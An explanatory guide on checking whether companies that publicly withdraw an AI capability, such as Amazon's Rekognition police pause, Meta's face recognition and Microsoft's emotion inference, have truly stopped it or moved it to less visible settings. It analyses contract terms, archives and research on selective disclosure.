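# When a company withdraws an AI capability in public: how to tell restraint from relocation

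## What a visible withdrawal is, and why companies make one

A company or public body makes a visible withdrawal when it announces that one of its AI systems will no longer do something people have objected to. On 14 January 2026, the social media platform X announced that the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or similar clothing (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026). Six days later, the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics reported in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) that Grok's own website and app could produce far more explicit pictures, including full nudity, than the version on X could.

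How to interpret such a gap depends on what the company gave up and where. A capability is something an AI system can do for a user, such as matching a face against a database or editing a photograph of a real person. A setting is a place where an organisation offers or uses that capability, such as a product, an app, a programming interface that other firms' software calls, a group of customers, a country, a partner or the company's own offices. A withdrawal is a public statement that the organisation has stopped, paused or limited a capability. Its scope is which capability, customers, uses, settings and countries the statement covers, and for how long. Most capabilities run in several settings at once, so a true statement about one setting can leave a reader knowing nothing about the rest.

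Five outcomes are possible after the announcement. Take an invented company, Orrin, whose software matches faces.

- Genuine restraint: the capability has stopped in every setting the organisation controls that a reasonable reader would take the withdrawal to cover. Orrin says it has ended face matching, and switches it off in its app, in its programming interface and for every customer.
- Narrow promise: the stated scope is small and the organisation keeps to it, even if the public understood something larger. Orrin says it will stop selling to police forces, does stop, and goes on selling to casinos.
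- Poor enforcement: the organisation tried to stop the capability in a setting and its safeguards failed. Orrin blocks face matching in its app, and users get round the block by cropping the photograph.
- Relocation: the capability has stopped in a visible setting and continues, unannounced, in a less visible one. Orrin says it has ended face matching, takes it out of the app, and keeps supplying it to casinos through a partner.
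- Reversal: the organisation openly resumes what it had withdrawn. Two years on, Orrin announces that face matching is back.

In the narrow promise and in the relocation the casinos get the same software. The difference lies in what Orrin told everybody else.

### What a company gains by dropping only the visible setting

Suppose Orrin earns $100 million a year from face matching, and criticism costs it $40 million a year in lost customers, departing staff and legal bills (both figures are invented). Most of the criticism concerns the phone app, because journalists can download it.

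| Setting | Revenue | Cost of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Phone app | 10 | 32 |
| Programming interface | 40 | 3 |
| Casinos and shops | 30 | 2 |
| Police contracts | 20 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Orrin keeps 60 million if it makes no changes, and nothing if it closes all four settings. If it closes only the app and lets the public believe that face matching is over, it loses a tenth of its revenue but avoids four fifths of the criticism. That leaves 90 million in revenue minus 8 million in costs from the remaining criticism, or 82 million.

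Orrin could also close the app and say plainly that the other three settings continue. Critics would then turn to those settings, and if the cost of criticism there tripled, from 8 million to 24 million, the company would keep 66 million. That is more than it would keep by changing nothing, but 16 million less than it would keep by closing the app and not mentioning the other settings. The 16 million is the only financial reason to choose relocation over a narrow promise.

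If there is a one-in-five chance each year that somebody finds the casino business, a penalty above 80 million would cancel the advantage of hiding it. Still, no penalty for concealment would lead this company to restraint, because it keeps 66 million by making an honest, narrow promise and nothing by closing fully. Such penalties can make companies disclose what they kept, but getting them to stop takes pressure on the settings where the capability is still used.

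Withdrawing a capability from a visible setting reduces criticism with little loss of revenue only if the criticism focuses on that setting and the money comes from elsewhere. This doesn't work for a company that earns most of its revenue from the product everyone can see, or for one whose critics hold the whole firm responsible wherever the capability runs.

### What research on corporate reputation has found

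Economists and sociologists studied this pattern in other industries long before AI companies faced it, and they have the most data on environmental claims. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as selectively releasing good news about a company's environmental or social record without fully releasing the bad, which involves no lying. In one of their examples, taken from a 2003 campaign report, the cruise line Royal Caribbean pointed to its advanced wastewater treatment, which it had installed on 3 of its 26 ships. Those three sailed in Alaska, where state law was strictest.

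Their model shows which companies have reason to do this. A company has two activities, and each turns out well, with value *u*, with probability *r*, or badly, with the lower value *d*. The manager learns each result with probability θ and may reveal it or keep it back, but cannot falsify it. The case that matters is the mixed record, where the manager knows of one success and one failure. If the company reveals only the success, an activist investigates. With probability α the activist finds the hidden failure and runs a campaign that costs the company *P*. The behaviour then turns on a single ratio,

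η = α*P* / (*u* − *d*),

the expected penalty divided by the most the company could gain from the deception.

When the penalty η is zero, every company with a mixed record reports only the good half. When the penalty is positive but small (η below one half), what a company reports also depends on its reputation. A company that people expect to do badly reports everything, because a success surprises them and one more failure hardly does. A company with a very good reputation reports nothing. Companies in between report selectively, because a success would still improve the public's opinion of them and a failure would still damage it.

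Once η reaches 1, selective reporting disappears, and a company's disclosure depends on whether *r*, its chance of success on each activity, is above or below 1/(2 − θ). If θ is one half, the threshold is about 0.67, so a company with a 40 per cent chance of success discloses its mixed record in full, and one with an 80 per cent chance keeps quiet. Lyon and Maxwell warn that the threat of exposure can make some companies "clam up". A well-regarded AI company that expects to be attacked for any partial limit may keep making partial limits but stop announcing them, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check. The model covers only what companies say about their activities and leaves out how they choose which activities to run.

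Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured selective disclosure among 4,750 listed companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates companies' environmental damage. For each company, they calculated the share of its relevant environmental indicators, such as tons of a given pollutant, for which it published worldwide figures. They then subtracted the share of its estimated damage, in money, that those published indicators accounted for, which gave a score between −1 and 1.

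In one illustration, a railroad publishes figures for 22 of 27 pollutants, or 81 per cent, but those 22 account for only 51 per cent of the damage, so its score is the difference, 0.30. In an extreme case, a company scores 0.98 because it publishes 99 of 100 indicators but omits one that accounts for 10,000 times as much damage as any other.

*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* reports as its main result that more environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, above all in countries where they faced more scrutiny and more exposure to global norms. In an earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel, whose figures may differ from the published ones, a company one standard deviation worse in environmental performance scored about 0.10 lower on selective disclosure, a little under half a standard deviation of that score. Neither the number of environmental groups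 per head nor a country's civil liberties had an effect by itself in that draft, but both were associated with less selective disclosure among heavy polluters. Watchdogs probably matter most to companies with poor environmental records. This fits the Lyon and Maxwell model, in which the companies that pressure pushes into full disclosure are those with poor prospects.

The measure applies well to AI. A company that closes nine settings out of ten has done little if the tenth holds most of the use, and counting closed settings would miss this. The finding needs more care because it is a correlation in voluntary reports from two decades ago, and full disclosure does not stop a company from polluting. The score also fails to distinguish a company that publishes nothing from one that publishes everything, since both get zero. Still, the result gives some reason to expect companies to be least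 candid where nobody is looking. Lyon reached a similar view in later work, saying in the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely".

The closest measured parallel to relocation is the trade in polluting factories. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that companies under environmental pressure sell these factories to companies under less pressure, and that the buyers have supply-chain links or joint ventures with the sellers. Pollution did not fall after the sales. The sellers promoted their sustainability policies on later calls with investors, received better environmental, social and governance ratings, and had lower compliance costs. Xu asked, "Where are those polluting assets actually going to go?" in an account by Gies College of Business (2025), where Xu teaches.

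Companies sell factories for many reasons, but Duchin and colleagues found most of the pattern only in sales of polluting plants, not in sales of clean ones, which suggests that environmental pressure was the cause. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because a manufacturer gives up the factory it sells, while an AI company keeps its software when a partner gets a copy. If anything, that makes relocation easier for an AI company than for a manufacturer.

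This can happen without anyone planning a deception. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt policies and departments partly because society expects them to, and that the policies often fit badly with the daily work. Managers respond by keeping the official structure in place for outsiders to see while the work follows practical needs, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The organisation keeps inspection to a minimum because it would reveal the gap, and outsiders often avoid looking too. For example, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

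Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith inside such organisations is "in no way fraudulent". Their essay illustrates a theory without testing it, but it describes a plausible course of events in a large AI company. The policy team announces a limit and believes in it. The team that looks after business customers is never told to change anything, and nobody has the job of comparing its work with the announcement. An outsider would see relocation, though there might be no memo recording a decision to relocate.

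### When an announcement carries information

If sincere and insincere companies can issue the same press release, a reader learns very little from the release alone. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the general condition for a signal to be informative, using an example from hiring. Employers cannot see in advance how productive an applicant is, but they can see schooling. Applicants in one group are worth 1 to the employer, and each unit of education has a cost to them of 1, counting effort as well as money. Applicants in the other group are worth 2, and their cost per unit is only one half. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and a wage of 1 to everyone else.

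Applicants from the first group skip the schooling if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, which means *y*\* is above 1. Applicants from the second group get the schooling if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1, which means *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, even though education in the example makes nobody more productive. If schooling cost both groups the same, the sorting would fail because everyone would make the same choice.

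A promise to withdraw a capability is likewise informative only if it costs an insincere company more than a sincere one. Suppose Orrin closes its app and signs a clause that pays its customers 100 million dollars if anyone finds face matching in a setting it claims to have closed. If Orrin is telling the truth, the clause costs it almost nothing. If the casinos still have the software and the chance of discovery is one in five, the clause's expected cost is 20 million dollars, more than the 16 million Orrin gained by keeping quiet. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has examined the wider question of how governments can judge the intentions of AI developers.

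Reputation might serve the same purpose as such a clause. Spence confined his argument to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for reliable signals. Large AI companies make announcements often and have a reputation to lose, but this restrains them only if breaking a promise hurts them. The evidence from climate pledges is discouraging. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability* (2026), a working paper on green claims that cost almost nothing to make, cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which markets reacted only mildly when companies missed their own carbon targets.

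### When visibility is part of the harm

Companies have a good reason, unrelated to revenue, to close the public setting first. An abusive image that a chatbot posts beneath a woman's photograph, in a thread her colleagues read, does harm that the same image on a stranger's hard disk has not yet done. It humiliates her in front of people she knows and shows everyone who reads the thread what to type to get another.

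Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found that the Grok account on X posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over 24 hours in early January. Ending those posts does real good even if no private user changes their habits. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in around half of the account's images at the turn of the year and in fewer than a tenth by 13–14 January. X made its announcement on the 14th, so earlier steps probably account for most of the drop.

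Companies also limit products in stages, often for practical reasons. Engineers can switch off a feature in the company's own app in an afternoon, but business customers may have contracts with notice periods, and a filter that suits one product may block legitimate work in another. The Grok limits came in stages. On 9 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and left the standalone app open to everyone. Five days later, X extended the limit on editing to cover subscribers as well. Someone who looked partway through such a sequence could easily mistake an unfinished withdrawal for a relocation.

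The argument from visibility is strongest where the harm needs an audience, and it is much weaker for face matching. Someone the police arrest on a false match suffers just as much if nobody outside the station ever learns that software was involved, and the least visible setting may well be the most dangerous one. A good reason for starting with the public setting also does not explain silence about the others. A company that really is working in stages can easily publish the dates of the next ones, whereas a company with no second stage in mind would be giving outsiders a date on which they could show that it had not followed through.

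## Reading the announcement: what exactly was given up

The first step in checking a withdrawal is to save a dated copy of the announcement, because companies edit and delete web pages. A local copy is useful, but a capture in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive, is stronger evidence in a dispute because neither side controls it. Anything spokespeople tell journalists in the first few days is also worth saving, including refusals to comment.

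The checker then splits the statement into the parts of its scope:

- Capability: which function of the system stops?
- Customer: who loses access?
- Use: which purposes does the limit cover?
- Setting: does it reach every product, programming interface, reseller and partner?
- Country: where does it apply?
- Duration: when does it start, what happens to customers who already have access, and when or on what condition does it end?
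- Exceptions: who may carry on, and for what?

Each part is marked as stated if the company put it into words, implied if an ordinary reader would infer it from the context, and absent if neither the words nor the context settle it. A stated part that depends on an undefined word deserves a separate note.

Where part of an announcement is vague, implied or missing, it helps to write down both the narrowest reading that would keep the statement true and the widest reading an ordinary person would take from it. Suppose Orrin, the invented face-matching company, announces that it "no longer offers face matching to police". The narrowest reading is that Orrin signs no new contracts with city forces in its home country, while existing contracts continue and a reseller serves everyone else. The widest is that no police officer anywhere can use the software. Any arrangement that fits the narrow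 reading but not the wide one is worth checking and asking the company about, and if Orrin meant the wide reading, it can answer most of those questions in one word.

### Why the contract matters more than the press statement

A company's contract terms are better evidence of what it has committed itself to than its press statement. Customers accept the terms by using the service, and the company can cut off a customer who breaks them. Lawyers also choose the wording expecting a dispute, in which the company will quote the contract. The press statement is the better guide to what the public thinks it was promised, so a checker needs to read both texts and report any gap between them as the first finding.

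The terms for one product are often spread across several documents. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing subsidiary, has a general customer agreement, a long set of service terms with clauses for each product, and an acceptable use policy. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024) also apply to products that handle faces and voices. A limit on a capability may appear in only one of these documents.

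Dating a change in the terms takes a few minutes if the archive holds enough captures. The checker searches the last capture before the announcement and a much later one for the product's name. If the clause appears only in the later capture, the checker opens one halfway between and keeps halving the gap until two neighbouring captures remain, one without the clause and one with it. The company made the change between those two dates. The archive had 457 captures of the AWS service terms from August 2014 to February 2022, an average of about one every six days, so this method can often date a change to within a week.

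Text-comparison software then finds any other edits. Diffchecker's *AWS Terms and Conditions* compares versions of the AWS page from January and March 2022 and finds about 100 changed words in nearly 4,000, which few people would spot by eye. The archive's banner should be removed first, because the software counts the dates in it as changes.

Some companies keep their own record of changes to their terms. AWS (2020) put a "See What's Changed" link at the top of its customer agreement of 30 June 2020, and a copy of that agreement survives on a reseller's website. AWS (2025) also keeps online a superseded version of its service terms, dated 8 August 2025. These records are useful for cross-checking, but the company decides what goes into them.

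Contract terms set out what customers may do, but that does not mean anyone enforces them. A company can only enforce a limit on police if it knows which of its customers are police.

### Amazon's pause, part by part

On 10 June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a pause in police use of Rekognition, an AWS service that analyses images and video. The post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, has only two paragraphs. The first covers the pause and its exceptions, and in the second, Amazon hopes that a year will give Congress time to pass rules. A spokeswoman declined to add anything, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*.

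The table sets each part of the post beside the AWS service terms dated 11 May 2026, under which the pause is still in force.

| Part of the scope | Amazon's post, June 2020 | Mark | AWS service terms, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | "facial recognition technology" | Stated, undefined | The "face comparison feature" |
| Customer | "police" | Stated, undefined | "police departments", undefined |
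| Use | No purpose named | Implied: every police use | Criminal investigations |
| Setting | No mention of resellers, partners or existing accounts | Absent | No mention |
| Country | Only a reference to Congress | Implied: United States | No country named, in terms for customers worldwide |
| Duration | One year | Stated | No end date |
| Exceptions | Organisations "like" three named ones, to help trafficking victims and missing children | Stated, open-ended | Finding or identifying missing persons |

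The exceptions are for organisations "like" Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics, so there is room for others. Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police* described Marinus as a company that gives law enforcement tools for finding and shutting down human trafficking. Amazon had therefore left a way for its software to help police through another firm. It disclosed this, but a reader would need to know what Marinus does to notice. The same article called the measure a pause on "direct sales", which is narrower than the "police use" in Amazon's post.

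The post let three organisations carry on, none of them a police force. The contract clause, by contrast, restricts only police departments, so its exception for missing persons can apply only to them. A department may run face comparison to look for a missing person, which nobody could have learned from the post.

The limit to criminal investigations was also new. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reported a similar check of archived terms. A capture from 24 June 2020 did not mention the pause, and the words "criminal investigations" appeared only in captures from 26 June onwards. Amazon therefore announced the pause in a blog post about two weeks before adding it to the service terms.

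Amazon may have made a broad promise while public attention was high and narrowed it once attention had moved on. Or it may have announced the decision in a hurry, and its lawyers then needed two weeks to turn it into a clause. The captures are consistent with both explanations. They rule out a third, that Amazon first put a broad ban into the contract and later narrowed it, because the earliest version with any pause in it already had the limit.

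The clause is also oddly soft, more a notice about Amazon's policy than a rule for the customer. In it, Amazon says it "has implemented a moratorium" on this use, whereas a few lines earlier AWS tells customers they "may not" use Rekognition for sustained surveillance of a person without independent review. A police department would still understand what the clause means.

In May 2021, with the one-year pause nearly over and no law passed, Amazon extended it indefinitely. Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium* reported that a spokesperson would give no further detail. The original pause had an end date and a stated purpose, which was to wait for Congress. The extension removed the date and set no condition for ending the pause, so outsiders have no event to watch for. Amazon can end the pause whenever it likes, though "indefinite" is easy to mistake for "permanent".

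A year later, Amazon used the narrow wording in another document that few members of the public read, the 2022 proxy statement it sent to shareholders before their vote. It described the pause as covering police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Amazon was therefore using this wording before the dispute that drew attention to it. The original post doesn't include the narrower terms or the extension.

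### Project Tyr

US federal agencies must publish inventories of the AI they use. In January 2024, three and a half years after the pause began, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported a new entry in the Justice Department's inventory, headed "Amazon Rekognition – AWS – Project Tyr". The project was in its "initiation" phase, and the FBI planned to customise the software to find items containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images and video.

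The inventory page was dated October 2013, years before the order that required such inventories, so the date was useless. FedScoop narrowed down when the entry was added by using a consolidated government list from September 2023, which did not include it.

Civil-liberties groups took the news as a broken promise. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P., 2024), a New York privacy group, called it a "flagrant violation". Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, was more cautious, telling FedScoop that any supply of Rekognition to the department "would raise serious questions" about whether Amazon had deceived the public. Amazon replied that its pause applied to police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations, that the pause had not been relaxed, and that nothing in the inventory showed a violation.

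The reply depends on how Rekognition is built. It is a bundle of functions, and AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* have separate headings for most of them:

- Label detection names the objects and scenes in a picture, such as a car or a gun.
- Content moderation flags material such as nudity or violence.
- Text detection reads the words in an image.
- Facial analysis finds a face and describes it, without matching it to anyone.
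- Face comparison takes two faces and estimates how likely it is that they belong to the same person.
- Face search checks one face against a stored collection of faces.

To compare two faces, the software converts each one into a face vector, a list of numbers that summarises its features, and measures how close the two vectors are. In a search, it repeats that measurement across a collection of faces. Police need a search to identify a stranger, for example through a file of mugshots, but the contract clause mentions only comparison. In its terms, AWS describes comparison as detecting similarities between faces in different images. That is broad enough to include a search, and Amazon probably means it to, but adding two words to the clause would remove the doubt.

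These functions have separate commands, and each command needs its own permission. Computer Weekly gave the example of DetectLabels, which returns objects, and DetectFaces, which returns information about faces. An FBI team with permission only for DetectLabels could find photographs of guns but learn nothing about who was holding them. But a customer's own administrators normally grant permissions in AWS, so unless Amazon had blocked the face functions for the FBI's account, the bureau could have switched them on without buying anything new.

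The inventory entry doesn't make clear which functions the FBI used. Weapons and nudity fall under label detection and content moderation, and the entry doesn't mention face recognition. But "other identifying information" could mean faces as easily as licence plates or name badges, and the entry leaves open which AI techniques the project would involve. The news site NextGov had reported in 2019 that the FBI was piloting Rekognition's face matching on surveillance footage, and the Justice Department did not answer when FedScoop asked whether Tyr was the same project.

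Even proof of face comparison would not settle the question, because the FBI may not be a "police department", a phrase the service terms never define. They do define "Law Enforcement Agency", as a government body whose main work is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. When such an agency uses face comparison in a criminal investigation, the terms require a trained person to examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match in a way that could affect somebody's civil liberties. The agency must also publish a description of how it uses face recognition, and AWS gives an FBI statement as an example.

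Together, the clauses suggest that a city police force may not use face comparison in a criminal case, while a federal bureau may use it under conditions. The law-enforcement conditions may simply be left over from before the pause, since Amazon told shareholders in its proxy statement that it had written them in early 2020. In six years and many revisions of the terms, however, Amazon has not added a line on whether the pause covers federal agencies. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether it does, whether Amazon had restricted the FBI's access to the face functions, and whether local police could reach them through the FBI. Amazon repeated the wording about police departments and answered none of the three questions. The FBI declined to comment.

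On this evidence, the pause looks more like a narrow promise than a relocation. Nobody has shown that the FBI used face comparison under Project Tyr, and Amazon has kept to one definition of the pause since late June 2020. But the way Amazon published that definition counts against it. The company announced a pause on "police use" in a public post, put the narrower promise into a long contract two weeks later, and left the post unchanged. A reasonable reader of the post would assume that "police" included the FBI, so proof that the bureau had matched faces in criminal cases would make the pause look much more like a relocation, whatever the clause allows.

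Neither version of Amazon's pause covered armed forces. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*, relaying an investigation that the Guardian published on 16 November 2026, reported that Israel's military moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for face recognition and analysis. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool* notes that it is unclear whether the system ever became operational. Even if it did, Amazon did not break the pause, which applied to police departments. The wording of IBM's promise, made the same week in 2020, also limited its scope, covering only "general purpose" face recognition.

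### The claims of Charles Forrest

The most direct allegation that Amazon broke the pause comes from Charles Forrest, a former senior account manager at AWS in Britain. Amazon dismissed him in 2023 and says it did so for gross misconduct. Forrest says he was dismissed for whistleblowing, and he took the company to an employment tribunal.

According to Forrest's case documents, Britain's Police National Database had run Amazon's face recognition against all of its millions of mugshots, and the software was also in use in police body cameras and a young offenders' institution. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported these claims in 2024 but warned that nobody had verified the documents. It added that some passages seemed to treat any use of AWS as use of Rekognition. That is a serious weakness, because a police force can store files on Amazon's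 servers without using face recognition.

According to Biometric Update, Amazon first emphasized that a voluntary pause is not a legal obligation. The company then denied outright that it had breached the pause. It does not seem to have argued that the pause excluded British police, although most readers in 2020 had assumed it applied only in the United States. The contract names no country, so in this one respect it may cover more than the post appeared to.

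Amazon also never publicly promised to close accounts that police already held, as Biometric Update's *Amazon firm* points out. The article cites Financial Times reporting that British police kept and used Rekognition after the announcement. Police could use those accounts to read number plates without contradicting the post or the contract, but using them for face comparison in criminal cases would contradict both.

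Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition used in Russia despite sanctions, says former employee* describes Forrest's other main allegation, that in 2020 Amazon agreed to supply its face recognition to VisionLabs, a Russian company, through what looked like a shell company in the Netherlands, and that use in Russia continued after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Amazon denies selling Rekognition to VisionLabs and has said it has no record of such a transaction. The allegation is about sanctions, and would be relevant to the pause only if the end user were a police force.

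The litigation has not tested any of this. The Employment Tribunal's *Mr C Forrest v Amazon Web Services EMEASARL UK Branch Others* records that in June 2024 a judge refused both sides' requests to throw out parts of each other's case and left the disputed facts for a full hearing. In a separate decision, a tribunal struck out claims by Forrest over a missed deadline for a list of issues. On 10 June 2025, an appeal judge found that this was an error of law because the tribunal had not considered whether a fair trial was still possible, according to *EAT sets key precedents on striking out for non-compliance* by Cloisters, the barristers' chambers that represented Forrest.

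*Amazon Web Services Manager Loses Whistleblowing Claim* (Beaver, November 2025) reported that a tribunal had rejected the claim of a former AWS senior account manager, whom the report's summary does not name. The claimant said they lost their job after a complaint about a conflict of interest in how the company handled a separate employment dispute. The job title matches Forrest's, and Forrest had an earlier claim against AWS, but that is not enough to be sure this was the same person.

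Even a final ruling against Forrest would reveal little about the pause. An employment tribunal decides why a company dismissed someone and whether it acted lawfully, and it can do so without finding out what software the police were running. Amazon's dismissal of Forrest could be fair or unfair whether or not the company supplied face comparison to British forces.

Evidence on that question would have to come from the police or from public contracts. AWS offers Rekognition to British public bodies in general, and its January 2026 listing includes storage for face collections, the sets of faces that a search runs against (AWS, 2026). The listing does not show whether any police force has taken up the offer.

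## Listing the settings where the capability could continue

Once the scope is written down, the checker lists every setting where the capability could continue after the announcement, before looking for any evidence. People who start by searching tend to stop at the first thing they find, and afterwards they cannot tell a setting they checked and found empty from one they never thought of. Listing first is also fairer to the organisation, because a checker who has already written down what innocent use of a product looks like is less likely to mistake it for something worse.

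The checker can build most of the list by changing one part of the scope at a time and asking whether the organisation could still deliver the capability in that form and whether the announcement rules it out. Suppose again that Orrin, the invented face-matching company, says it "no longer offers face matching to police". Changing the customer adds prisons, border guards and private security firms to the list. Changing the country adds police forces abroad. Changing the supplier adds the reseller with a licence for Orrin's software, and changing the name of the function adds whatever Orrin now sells as "person search".

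Only settings that the organisation controls belong on the list. A reseller counts if Orrin can end its licence, but a copy of the software that a stranger downloaded years ago does not. Internal use also counts, although outsiders need other methods to see it. For each entry, the checker notes the trace of continued use that an outsider could find, and any harmless activity that would leave the same trace.

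### Another product of the same company

Large companies often build a capability once and connect several products to it, so taking it out of one product may involve little more than removing a menu item. Traces of the capability in other products appear in help pages, privacy notices, app permissions and the app's code. Many of these traces turn out to be harmless. For example, a camera app that draws a box round a face to focus is detecting the face without identifying the person.

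In November 2021, Meta shut down the system that recognised people in Facebook photographs and suggested their names for tagging. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. In *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, Pesenti (2021), then Meta's vice-president for AI, promised that the company would delete more than a billion face templates. The post also listed uses that Meta still thought acceptable, including getting people back into locked accounts, verifying identity in financial products, unlocking personal devices, and preventing fraud and impersonation. Pesenti described a "company-wide move" away from broad identification, which readers could easily mistake for a company-wide end to face recognition.

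Three years later, Meta brought face recognition back to Facebook. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024) described two uses. When Meta's systems flag an advertisement as a possible scam that uses a celebrity's picture, software compares the face in the advertisement with the celebrity's profile pictures. If the faces match and the advertisement is a scam, Meta blocks it. Meta deletes the face data either way. People who have lost access to an account can also upload a video selfie, which the software compares with the account's profile pictures. Meta said that scammers keep changing their tactics and that face recognition helps it catch them faster and more accurately. By September 2025, the scam protection covered nearly 500,000 public figures.

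Meta announced all this, and the uses fit the exceptions in the 2021 post, so here Meta kept a narrow promise. But the terms of consent changed, because the old system recognised only people who had opted in. In 2024 Meta enrolled public figures itself and let them opt out, except in Britain and the European Union, where they have to opt in. Meta also lists the current uses on a public help page, *How we are using facial recognition technology on images*.

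Meta's smart glasses are a harder case. In June 2026, WIRED reported that the Meta AI app, which works with the glasses, contained face-recognition software that Meta called NameTag internally. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, confirmed this by static analysis (reading a program's code without running it). EFF said that the software, once active, would turn every new face in front of the glasses into a list of 2,048 numbers and compare it with the faces already in the wearer's database. Meta had not yet made the feature available to users. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), the code had been in the app since January and was on 50 million phones. Meta removed it a day after WIRED's story and denied that the two were related.

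TechCentral.ie's *Meta secretly added facial recognition to its smart glasses* quotes a Meta spokesman as saying that "nothing has shipped to consumers" and that the company had made no final decision. That was true of the feature, but its code had shipped. A capability that no user can reach has not continued, so NameTag was not a relocation. Secretly adding the code is still hard to reconcile with the 2021 post, in which Pesenti said Meta would "continue to be public about intended use" when it explored recognition on people's own devices.

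TechCentral.ie also cited New York Times reporting on an internal Meta memo from 2025 about the glasses. According to the memo, Meta expected to launch at a time when likely critics "would have their resources focused on other concerns". This is unusually clear evidence of a company weighing how much attention a capability will attract.

Accounts of the 2021 withdrawal differ on how much it covered. *Urge transparency from Meta on its plan to integrate technology* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2026), which accompanied a letter from three US senators, says Meta abandoned face recognition "across its platforms" in 2021. Pesenti's list of continuing uses contradicts that, and a checker who started from the senators' version would mistake account recovery for a broken promise.

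The law on unreleased code is also unsettled. In June, an EFF lawyer thought Meta had no liability while the feature was unavailable to the public. Two parents and their children sued the company over it anyway in September, as AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reported.

### A programming interface

A company can remove a capability from its own app and keep supplying it through a programming interface, for use inside products that carry other firms' names. People who use those products may not know who supplies the capability. Developers need instructions to build with it, so evidence that it is still available is in technical documentation, version histories, price lists and notices that a function is about to end.

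Microsoft, by contrast, closed the interface in 2022 and kept the capability in an app of its own. Its Face API, part of the Azure cloud service, had let customers' software estimate a person's emotional state from a photograph. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* listed this function among those Microsoft was retiring, along with estimates of gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023.

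In the same announcement, Microsoft said it would keep using these functions for "controlled accessibility scenarios" in applications such as Seeing AI, which describes the world aloud to blind people. Its stated reason was the benefit to people with disabilities. Because Microsoft disclosed the exception and its purpose on the day of the withdrawal, the continued use in Seeing AI does not count as relocation.

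New and old Azure accounts had different cut-off dates. For just over a year, a tester would have found emotion inference gone from a new account but still working in an old one, and both results fit the announcement. Anyone who tests an interface during a notice period should record when the account was opened, or they may report access that is scheduled to end as a secret exception for favoured customers.

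Microsoft's commitment was also narrower than the headlines might suggest. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the retirement applied only to the Azure Face services. Microsoft said that other systems that claim to read emotions needed careful analysis, which is a much weaker commitment than ending them. A full list for this case would therefore include any Microsoft product that infers emotion from a voice, a video call or a piece of writing, even though, on the narrow reading, such a product would not break the promise.

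### A different group of customers

Many withdrawals apply to only one kind of customer. Amazon's pause, for example, did not cover armed forces. Evidence of continued sales appears in customer lists, published success stories, trade fair talks and job advertisements that ask for a security clearance. The most common innocent explanation for such evidence is that the customer buys a different product. An army that rents storage and email from a cloud company is a military customer, but that alone isn't evidence of work on weapons.

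Google's promises on military AI ruled out certain uses, though people often remember them as ruling out a customer. In 2018, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications the company would not pursue, after an uproar over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. As quoted by Data Center Dynamics, the list excluded weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally acceptable norms".

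Under that wording, Google could have sold an army translation software or a system for scheduling repairs without breaking its promise. A checker who recorded the promise as "Google has left defence work" would have wrongly counted every such sale as a breach. The phrase "principal purpose" also leaves a lot of room for interpretation, since software that identifies vehicles in drone footage could serve a rescue team or a missile crew.

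In February 2025, Google removed these pledges from its principles. In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments sharing the same values should work together. Fortune noted that the post did not mention the promises Google had dropped. A letter to Google from the Office of Senator Edward Markey made the same complaint, adding that the closest the post came was a vague line about pursuing AI responsibly. The removal was still easy to see by comparing the old and new pages.

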